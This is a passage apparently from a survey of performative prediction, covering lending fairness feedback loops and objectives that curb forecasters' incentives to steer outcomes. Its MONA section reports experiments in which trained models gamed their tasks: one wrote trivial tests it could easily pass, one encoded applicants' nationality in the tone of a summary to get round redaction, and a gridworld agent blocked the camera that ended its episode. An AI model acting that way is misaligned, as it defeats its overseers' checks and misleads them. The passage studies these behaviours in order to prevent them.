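Like the gaps in police patrol data, missing outcomes distort the record even if nobody's ability to repay has changed. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender might handle the interest-rate effect by making its predictions depend on the rate. They consider strategic changes by applicants harder to fix because these invalidate the correlations the model learned from past data.

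### Score changes after one loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules for lending help disadvantaged groups. In their model, a bank sets a credit-score cutoff for each of two groups. Let p be the chance that a borrower repays. In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default removes 150, so the expected change is

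75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A loan raises a borrower's score on average if p, the borrower's chance of repaying, is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 80%. The bank therefore refuses people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, although loans would raise their scores on average.

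Liu and colleagues plot a group's mean score change against the share of the group that receives loans, and call this the outcome curve. For example, suppose a group has five equal parts with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%, and the bank lends to the safest people first.

| Share receiving loans | Repayment chance of the last fifth added | Mean score change in the group |
|---|---|---|
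| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.3 |
| 80% | 45% | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −15.0 |

The group's mean score rises if the bank lends to fewer than about 82% of its members, stays the same at that rate and falls above it. A profit-maximising bank lends to only 20%. Compared with lending at that rate, lending to more people leaves the group better off up to a rate of about 62%, and worse off above it.

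Two common fairness criteria the bank might adopt are demographic parity, which requires it to lend to the same share of each group, and equality of opportunity, which requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. Suppose the group in the table is a small minority and the bank would lend to 90% of the majority. Under demographic parity, it would then lend to nearly 90% of the minority as well, and the minority's mean score would fall by about 7 points.

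Liu and colleagues prove that either criterion can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the score distributions and the sizes of the groups. Equality of opportunity can make the bank lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. In their model, maximising profit never lowers a group's mean score, provided that every loan expected to make a profit is also expected to raise the borrower's score.

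They applied the model to a FICO sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and compared black and white borrowers. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers. Equality of opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects to each other, and neither lowered it. When the bank lost ten times as much, it lent more cautiously and none of the three policies lowered the mean score.

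The researchers took the score distributions and default rates from data but chose the score changes of +75 and −150 themselves. With a smaller penalty for default, the decline would begin at a higher lending rate. They also assumed that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, it lends too little, and fairness criteria are more likely to help.

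Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead maximise the group's expected score improvement subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, such a bank would lend to 40% of the group if the limit allowed it. The bank would need an accurate model of how loans affect scores, which the fairness criteria do not require.

### Many rounds of lending

D'Amour and colleagues extended this model to many steps, as Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. In their simulation, applicants can return for further loans, so each decision affects the scores the bank sees later. They compared a bank that maximised its immediate profit with one that did so under an equality of opportunity constraint.

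After 100 steps, equality of opportunity had produced a wider gap in credit scores than profit maximisation. The bank sometimes set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, and the extra defaults then lowered that group's scores. The one-step FICO results were more favourable to equality of opportunity, which did about as well as profit maximisation. The 100-step result is still consistent with the general theory of Liu and colleagues, which allows for such overlending.

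The disadvantaged group also received many more loans under equality of opportunity. Srinivasan points out that the policy looks worse if welfare is measured by credit scores, but could look better if it is measured by access to loans.

The simulations also suggest that a lender can't ensure equal opportunity over time by enforcing it at every step. Suppose that in each group, a lender approves 40% of the people who would repay in year 1 and 80% in year 2. Group 1 has 100 such people in year 1 and 300 in year 2, while group 2 has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the lender approves 70% of the people who would repay in group 1 and 50% in group 2.

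*FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending under many settings, finds that the long-run result depends on the bank's gains and losses on loans as well as its lending policy.

### Learning only from accepted applicants

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows how repayment depends on credit scores. A real lender has to learn this, and it sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this problem can cause retraining to produce a poor model even if applicants do not respond to the model.

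In one example, every applicant would repay a loan. A feature x equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero. If the lender could see every outcome, it would choose θ = 0 and accept everyone. But if θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the best fit to their data is θ = B. The lender then keeps refusing the other 90% and can't learn from its data that they would have repaid.

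Retraining converges in this example, but to the wrong model. A lender that starts at θ = 0 stays there, while any lender that starts above zero moves to B after one round. Selective labels therefore invalidate the guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues that, under their conditions, retraining leads to the stable model for the whole population.

Valdrighi and colleagues restore part of this guarantee by assigning a range, which they call a confidence interval, to each refused applicant's chance of repaying. The lender fits its model to the observed outcomes of accepted applicants and to a smooth version of the worst case for refused ones.

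To find the ranges, the lender assumes that people with similar features have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between two people's features. If accepted applicants at the cutoff repay half the time, a refused applicant one unit away has a chance of between 35% and 65%. The range narrows if an earlier model accepted similar people, because the lender can also use their outcomes.

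Suppose that, if the lender saw every outcome, each retraining would multiply its model's distance from the stable model by at most η = αL/μ < 1. If the worst-case fit is always within κ of the fit to all outcomes, the lender's model ends up within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model. The bound on κ is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or knows their repayment chances more precisely. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the model converges, so it could keep moving within this distance.

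They tested the method in a simulation with 100,000 applicants per round over 400 rounds. The applicants' initial credit scores came from the FICO data, then changed in response to the model. The lender's objective included a penalty for treating black and white applicants differently. The ranges for refused applicants narrowed to an average of about 16% to 24%. Of the methods that could not see refused applicants' outcomes, the worst-case method came closest to the stable model. A method that reuses data from earlier rounds did no better than retraining on accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator, a common correction for missing outcomes, diverged.

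The method requires the lender to know how quickly repayment chances change with people's features. A lender with a strict cutoff cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, so the main experiments supplied the true value. Using a value 50% too high raised the final distance to the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28. A value 50% too low reduced it to 0.16, although the ranges might then exclude some people's true chances of repaying. The loss was the same in all three cases. A lender could estimate the value by accepting a few applicants at random, which the researchers tried in a further experiment.

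### Fairness as a long-term objective

A stable model fits the applicant population that results from its use, but those applicants may be worse off than they would be under another model. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, therefore include long-term fairness in the lender's objective. They measure long-term unfairness as the change in the final round's approval rate that group membership causes through applicants' features and earlier decisions. The lender minimises a weighted sum of prediction loss, long-term unfairness and the direct effect of group membership on each round's decisions.

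The fairness terms depend on future applicants, whom the model changes, so the objective is a form of performative risk. Hu and Zhang repeatedly retrain the model on simulated future applicants until the model stops changing. They compare it with three models that ignore feedback, using five rounds of artificial loan data.

| Model | Long-term unfairness, round 1 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 | Accuracy, round 5 |
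|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.058 | 0.340 | 91.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.180 | 0.481 | 72.5% |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.080 | 0.352 | 81.4% |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.040 | 0.002 | 69.2% |

The method improved fairness but lost a lot of accuracy, and the researchers gave it the true rule for how applicants' finances changed. Their convergence theorem also contains an inverted ratio. It allows a sensitivity of up to L/μ, but it relies on a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that requires a sensitivity below μ/L.

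Hu and Zhang do not discount later rounds, and their long-term fairness term counts only the last one. They always calculate prediction loss on the original data, so their method does not account for any profit the lender gains when earlier loans make borrowers safer.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to lending, which it describes as a Markov decision problem. The lender's objective is a discounted sum of profits, and its policy affects who applies later. The simulation includes 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men wealthier at the start. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. Wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group.

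Palit and colleagues argue that adding application rates to the state would not remove the difficulty, because the lender cannot observe them. In their simulator, however, each group's rate depends only on its mean wealth and a sum of its past approvals in which older approvals count less. The lender knows this sum, so it could plan with two numbers per group if it could estimate the wealth of people who do not apply. Learning how application rates respond to wealth and past approvals is harder, because a group that stops applying provides no new data.

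The lenders were trained with the performative policy gradient of Basu and colleagues, which accounts for how a policy affects its environment. The results below are averages over ten runs.

| Objective | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
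| Profit with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal opportunity made little difference because the lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates. Men still applied more often and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in an episode eventually fell to 1.8%. The penalty for unequal wealth kept affecting decisions because the wealth gap tended to reopen.

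These results differ from those of D'Amour and colleagues, in which profit maximisation did less harm than equality of opportunity. But defaulting does not hurt borrowers in this simulator, so generous lending cannot harm them as it can in Liu and colleagues' model. This favours objectives that lead to more loans.

Palit and colleagues also report that the performative learner beat an ordinary policy gradient on every measure. With profit as the only goal, the ordinary learner earned 1.1 million and approved almost everyone. A lender can avoid the worst credit risks without foresight, so poor training may explain much of this difference. The experiments used average rewards within each episode, so they do not show how the discount factor affects lending.

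*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) applies reinforcement learning when refused applicants' outcomes are missing. In a simulation with ten possible credit scores, its algorithm was as fair as a baseline with access to every outcome and achieved a higher reward.

### Lending at a loss to create better borrowers

An example shows how patient a lender has to be to accept losses now in exchange for safer borrowers later. Suppose new borrowers (group A) have a 75% chance of repaying and established borrowers (group B) have a 90% chance. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Its expected profit per loan is −0.25 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so a lender with γ = 0 lends only to group B.

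Now suppose that new borrowers who repay become established, with a 90% chance of repaying the next loan. Anyone who defaults drops to 40% and gets no more loans. Anyone the lender refuses stays the same. The discounted value of an established borrower is then

E = 0.5 + 0.9γE, so E = 0.5/(1 − 0.9γ).

A loan to a new borrower is worthwhile if −0.25 + 0.75γE is positive, which requires γ above 0.42. At γ = 0.9, each person in group A is worth 1.53 to the lender, despite the expected loss on the first loan.

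The required γ rises with the initial loss, as it does for other steering whose benefits come only later. The next table varies group A's chance of repaying the first loan and adds the expected score change from Liu and colleagues' formula.

| Chance of repaying the first loan | Expected profit on it | Lending pays if γ exceeds | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.42 | +18.8 |
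| 70% | −0.50 | 0.63 | +7.5 |
| 60% | −1.00 | 0.83 | −15.0 |
| 50% | −1.50 | 0.94 | −37.5 |
| 40% | −2.00 | never | −60.0 |

A lender with γ above about 0.71 would lend to some people whose scores it expects to fall, so Liu and colleagues' result that profit maximisation never lowers a group's mean score need not hold for a patient lender. When borrowers have a 60% chance of repaying, such a lender profits from those who repay and stops lending to the 40% who default. The group's mean score recovers in the next round because the established borrowers keep gaining points, so the average would hide the harm to the people who defaulted.

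The calculation also assumes that borrowers return to the same lender. If only half of those who repay come back after each loan, γ is effectively halved, and lending to group A at 75% requires a γ above 0.83. If fewer than about 42% come back each time, lending to group A is unprofitable at any γ. A competitor that can see the improved credit record may benefit from the risk the first lender took.

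A repaid loan might also show that a borrower was already reliable, rather than make them reliable. Suppose five sixths of group A always had a 90% chance of repaying and the rest had no chance. The group's overall chance is still 75%, and a single repayment identifies a reliable borrower. If the lender keeps lending to such borrowers even after a later default, it should lend to group A when γ is above 0.40, almost the same threshold as before. The lender can therefore profit from these loans whether or not they make anyone more reliable.

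To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence on what loans do to borrowers. Palit and colleagues point out that standard credit data sets are snapshots under one acceptance rule and don't include repeated decisions under different rules. A lender could compare later defaults on other debts among applicants just above and just below its cutoff, who are similar except that some received loans. This would estimate the effect of a loan on people near the cutoff, but not on those far below it.

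### When excluding a group pays

A profit-maximising lender refuses to lend to group A when the lender's discount factor is below the threshold in the table, or when too few borrowers return. Without loans, people in group A never become established, so the lender's calculation doesn't change and it refuses them again in every later round.

Scoring a model on accuracy can reward it for excluding group A, even when lending to that group would be profitable. With accurate forecasts, the expected squared error is 0.1875 for group A and 0.09 for group B. If the groups are equally large, the average is 0.139. If the lender refuses everyone in group A and scores the model only on observed outcomes, the average falls at once to 0.09. Even a model with γ = 0 then scores better by labelling group A too risky, because the lender observes no outcomes that could show the label is wrong.

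Suppose instead that the lender can observe what happens to refused applicants, perhaps from their loans elsewhere. It accepts anyone with a forecast of at least 70%, and refused applicants stop applying after one round. If the lender forecasts just below 70% for group A, it understates the group's chance of repaying by about five points. This raises the average prediction loss by 0.00125 in the first round but lowers it by 0.049 in every later round, so it reduces the total discounted loss if γ is above about 0.025. At γ = 0.9, the lender gives up a profit of 1.53 per person in group A for this improvement in accuracy.

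Interest rates can also give a forecaster scored on accuracy an incentive to favor exclusion. Suppose higher forecasts of default lead to higher rates, and default follows the linear model with α = 0.3 and one forecast scored after borrowers respond. The forecaster then exaggerates how far each group's default rate is from 50%, as the drug company did. The default rate rises from 70% to 74.5% in a group that only a very high-cost lender would serve, and falls from 30% to 25.5% in a lower-risk group. The gap between them grows from 40 to 49 percentage points.

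## Objectives that remove or limit the incentive to steer

A lender that scores its default forecasts after borrowers respond to them rewards its model for widening the gap between groups. Researchers have proposed several objectives that would weaken or remove this incentive, though they would usually make the forecasts less accurate or less useful.

The main drug example (α = 0.3, β = 0.56, a natural cure rate of 70%, γ = 0.9) can be used to compare these objectives. An accurate company announces 70% every round and has an expected loss of 0.210 per round. A company that minimises its total discounted loss ends up announcing 100%, which raises the cure rate to 90.5% and lowers the expected loss to 0.095 per round. An objective that stops this steering more than doubles the company's loss, but patients get a correct forecast instead of one that is 9.5 points too high.

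### Counting only the next loss

The simplest remedy is to count only the current round's loss and measure it before patients respond. Tsoy and colleagues showed that this removes the incentive to steer, so the drug company announces 70%, though the forecast can be out of date if the population is moving for other reasons. Counting only the current round's loss but measuring it after patients respond still rewards steering, because the forecast changes the outcome within that round.

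The way a company collects outcomes determines which case applies. Suppose it scores each forecast on four weeks of patients, and patients start responding to the forecast after one week. Three quarters of the outcomes then reflect the response, and the best one-step forecast is 78.2%. If the company used only the first week's patients, the best forecast would be 70% again.

The company also has to use the short horizon when it chooses between models. If it compared them after a year of use, it would again reward delayed effects, unless it could use context swapping.

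### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast only when it could not have affected the outcome. The paper studies "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. With a small probability, an automated process hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever happens. With squared error, the best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

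*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that the design cuts one of two causal links. Hiding the answer cuts the link from the answer to the world, and fixing the reward at zero cuts the link from the world to the reward. In either case, the answer can't increase the reward by changing the world, so *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) concludes that the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears.

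The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This does no harm in the main drug example, where the cure rate is 70% whether the company announces 70% or nothing. But with the first section's drug, 60% of patients recover if they expect nothing, so the oracle announces 60% and 72% recover. Ordinary retraining would reduce this error, but the oracle repeats it indefinitely because it learns only from hidden rounds.

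Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the same problem with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would earn x if nobody saw the forecast earns 0.7x plus 0.6 times the forecast if investors see it. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company with x = 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

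Hidden rounds have drawbacks. A system that hides one forecast in a hundred can learn only from that one. Someone must also be able to check the answer without having read the forecast. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work must be willing to try the treatment when the forecast is hidden.

When an oracle's answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world that the second has influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) repeats this warning. A traffic app would have this problem if drivers opened a rival app whenever its forecast was hidden.

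Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid a longer horizon by shutting the oracle down after each answer. If the drug company instead minimised its total discounted loss over all hidden rounds, the incentive to steer would return through the population's memory. Published forecasts would raise the cure rate, and part of the increase would carry over into hidden rounds, making those rounds easier to predict. When hidden rounds are rare, the discounted influence M is about 0.44, which is lower than the 0.60 for ordinary scoring after the response but still enough for the company to end up announcing 100%.

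The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a short approved list. The oracle still has an incentive to steer, but the list limits the damage it can do. If the drug company could announce only 65%, 70% or 75%, a patient planner would settle on 75%, and the cure rate would rise to just 73.4%. The design still requires a separate score for each answer, because several answers that are harmless alone could be dangerous together.

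### Excluding gains that pass through the population

A one-step objective rules out all planning, including planning that has nothing to do with changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes an objective that rules out only some of it. The designer marks part of the state, such as users' preferences, as "delicate", and the objective excludes any gain that an action produces by changing that part. To calculate the remaining gain, the designer replaces the delicate state's real future with the one that would have followed from some default behaviour.

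In a toy example, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long path and collects 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the objective excludes only gains the agent creates by moving the person.

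For a drug company that only publishes forecasts, the cure rate is the delicate state. If the company scores forecasts before patients respond, the path-specific objective gives the same forecast as the one-step objective at every horizon, because later cure rates no longer depend on the forecast. A company that also decides how much of the drug to produce can still plan production years ahead.

Suppose the company scores its forecast against the cure rate that would have followed if it had announced a default figure instead. If scoring comes after the response, the result depends on that default.

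| Default announcement | Best forecast | Cure rate after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 79.0% | 72.7% |

The path-specific objective removes the company's incentive to move the cure rate in all of these rows, but a poor default still moves it. If the company applies the first default every round, starting each time from the latest cure rate, its forecast settles at 60.3% and the cure rate at 63.4%. The paper calls a state "stable" if such side effects are unlikely to be harmful, and says that proving stability is an open problem.

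The researchers tested three defaults on the news-site simulation of Krueger and colleagues: readers' initial interests, their interests under random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests change. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

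The researchers applied the objective to the score that population-based training used to select recommenders. If they had applied it only to each recommender's own training, selection on real clicks could have brought the incentive back.

The excluded gains are hard to estimate outside a simulation. According to the paper, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so a company would need a model of its population or strong assumptions.

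### Penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues keep the gains from steering in the objective but add a penalty for steering. Their penalised long-horizon recommender maximises the sum of the three values they used to measure influence. These values are based on users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of the same items rose from −0.08 to 6.21 under initial preferences and from −1.09 to 4.57 under the random-recommendation preferences. The recommender was trained on these same three values, so the improvement shows that the penalty works as designed but is weaker evidence that users are better off.

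A real company would have to estimate preferences from past clicks. When the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with a model estimated this way, the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

For the drug company, suppose that each round's loss, measured before patients respond, includes a penalty of w(p − b)², where b is a baseline cure rate. If the baseline is the natural level π, the company's resting forecast exceeds that level by

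Mπ / (1 − A − M + wAM),

where A is the long-run influence from the earlier section on horizons, provided that the forecast stays below 100%. A larger w makes this smaller but never zero.

| Penalty weight w | Resting forecast | Cure rate | Forecast loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.5% | 0.095 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 0.136 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 74.6% | 0.190 |
| 20 | 71.5% | 71.0% | 0.206 |

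A weak penalty may not change the forecast, since the company keeps announcing 100% until w exceeds about 1.6. A strong enough penalty remains effective at longer horizons. With w = 5, raising γ from 0.9 to almost 1 increases the forecast only from 76.7% to 77.0%, because the company gives more weight to future penalties as well as future gains.

The wrong baseline can create an incentive to steer. Suppose a drug's cure rate is 70% now but would naturally fall to 50%, and the company penalises any departure from 70% with w = 5. The company then settles on a forecast of 83.4% to hold the cure rate at 72.8%. With the natural path as the baseline, the same penalty lets both the forecast and the cure rate fall to 50%. Carroll and colleagues recognise this problem and say they do not want a system that actively keeps users' preferences fixed. Their random-recommendation baseline allows preferences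 to change, but it penalises even benign changes that random recommendations would not have produced.

### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* combines one-step training with an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. The learner gets credit for a plan only if the overseer expects it to help. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The learner can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

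The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods in each.

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it wrote trivial tests that were easy to pass. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
- A language model removed the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and scored about as well as possible without that information.
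- An agent in a grid world earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, after which a camera ended the episode. Agents with longer training horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second block. The MONA agent did not.

These settings are small and purpose-built, and two of them have only two steps, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter elsewhere. The incentive returned in the loan setting when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of a model make the final decision. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the approval now depended on the signal's effect.

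In the drug example, the company announces 70% if the overseer approves only of accurate forecasts. If the overseer instead approves forecasts according to how much they should reduce the next round's loss, the company announces 75.9%, like the two-round planner. If the overseer correctly estimates the reduction in loss over all later rounds and approves forecasts on that basis, the company acts like the full planner and eventually announces 100%. MONA therefore removes steering that the overseer does not foresee, but the overseer can still reward steering, knowingly or not.

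With MONA, the learner also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

### Predictors trained without regard to consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system trained to predict without pursuing goals in the world. The paper warns that a system trained to maximise its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable. Even a system that only tries to be right could choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a bank might survive if depositors hear that it has a 5% chance of failing and collapse if they hear 95%, so either forecast would look accurate.

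*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this with consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of the predictor's published outputs are never used as a training signal. This rules out rewarding the predictor for real-world results. It also rules out choosing among saved versions of the predictor by their error after deployment, as the company with two drug programs did when it kept the version that exaggerated.

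The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence. If the company asks what cure rate would follow an announcement of q, the answer for the first section's drug is 0.6 + 0.2q. This formula gives the result of every possible announcement, so the predictor does not have to find a forecast that comes true. The company then has to choose whether to announce 75%, which is accurate; 83.3%, which has the lowest squared error; or 100%, which cures the most patients. If the company always picks the announcement with the lowest squared error, it steers just as before, even though the predictor has no incentive to.

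*AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one component of a safe system, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. A company that follows the rule also loses a useful test, because it can no longer choose models by how well they perform in use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* considers whether training could pass through dangerous predictors before it reaches the honest one.

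### When steering is the purpose

All of these proposals aim to suppress a forecast's influence, but schools that forecast which students will drop out want to change the outcome. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* points out that if a school successfully helps a high-risk student, the original forecast looks wrong.

Suppose a student has a 50% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the school helps everyone whose forecast is below 60%. No forecast can match the chance that results from it. If the forecast is 50%, the school helps the student and the chance rises to 80%. If the forecast is 80%, the school doesn't help and the chance stays at 50%. Expected squared error is lowest for a forecast just under 60%, which is not the student's chance of graduating either with or without help.

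Retraining makes matters worse. In a year when every such student gets help, 80% graduate. The new model, trained on that year's records, forecasts 80%, so the school withdraws its help and only 50% graduate. The next model forecasts 50%, and the cycle repeats.

Kim and Perdomo propose predicting the outcome under each possible decision and stating separately what the decision should achieve. For this student, the predictor gives an 80% chance of graduating with help and 50% without. A district that wants the most graduates uses the loss 1 − y, where y is 1 for a graduate and 0 otherwise, so it provides the help. A list ordered by risk would rank a student whose chance would rise only from 20% to 25% above this student, although helping this student would add six times as much to the expected number of graduates.

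An explicit welfare objective can also reverse the direction of steering. When the natural cure rate was 30%, minimising squared error led the drug company to announce 15%, which lowered the rate. A company that maximises cures would announce 100% and raise the rate to 51%. This steering helps patients, but it relies on a false announcement that they would probably stop believing. A school can help a student without publishing a false forecast, so the case for open steering is much stronger when the decision is separate from what people are told.

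Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor, which they call a performative omnipredictor, can support nearly optimal decisions for many different losses, including ones that reward steering in opposite directions. A school district could change its goals without retraining the predictor. The predictor can be simpler than the real process behind the outcomes, and ordinary supervised learning can find it, given data from randomly assigned decisions. Collecting such data in a school would mean randomly withholding help from some students who might need it.

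In their framework, a decision can change a student's outcome but not the student's recorded features or who enrols later, so it does not cover a population with memory. If help for this year's students also changed next year's intake, the district would need to include that effect in a longer-term welfare objective.

Evidence on whether early-warning systems help students is mixed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. But Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that a University of California, Berkeley study found no improvement for students whom Wisconsin's system labelled high-risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) says that much about these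 systems remains unknown despite heavy investment.

Wisconsin's system ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 features to score students in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. Without those records, the state could estimate who was likely to drop out but not which students would benefit most from help.
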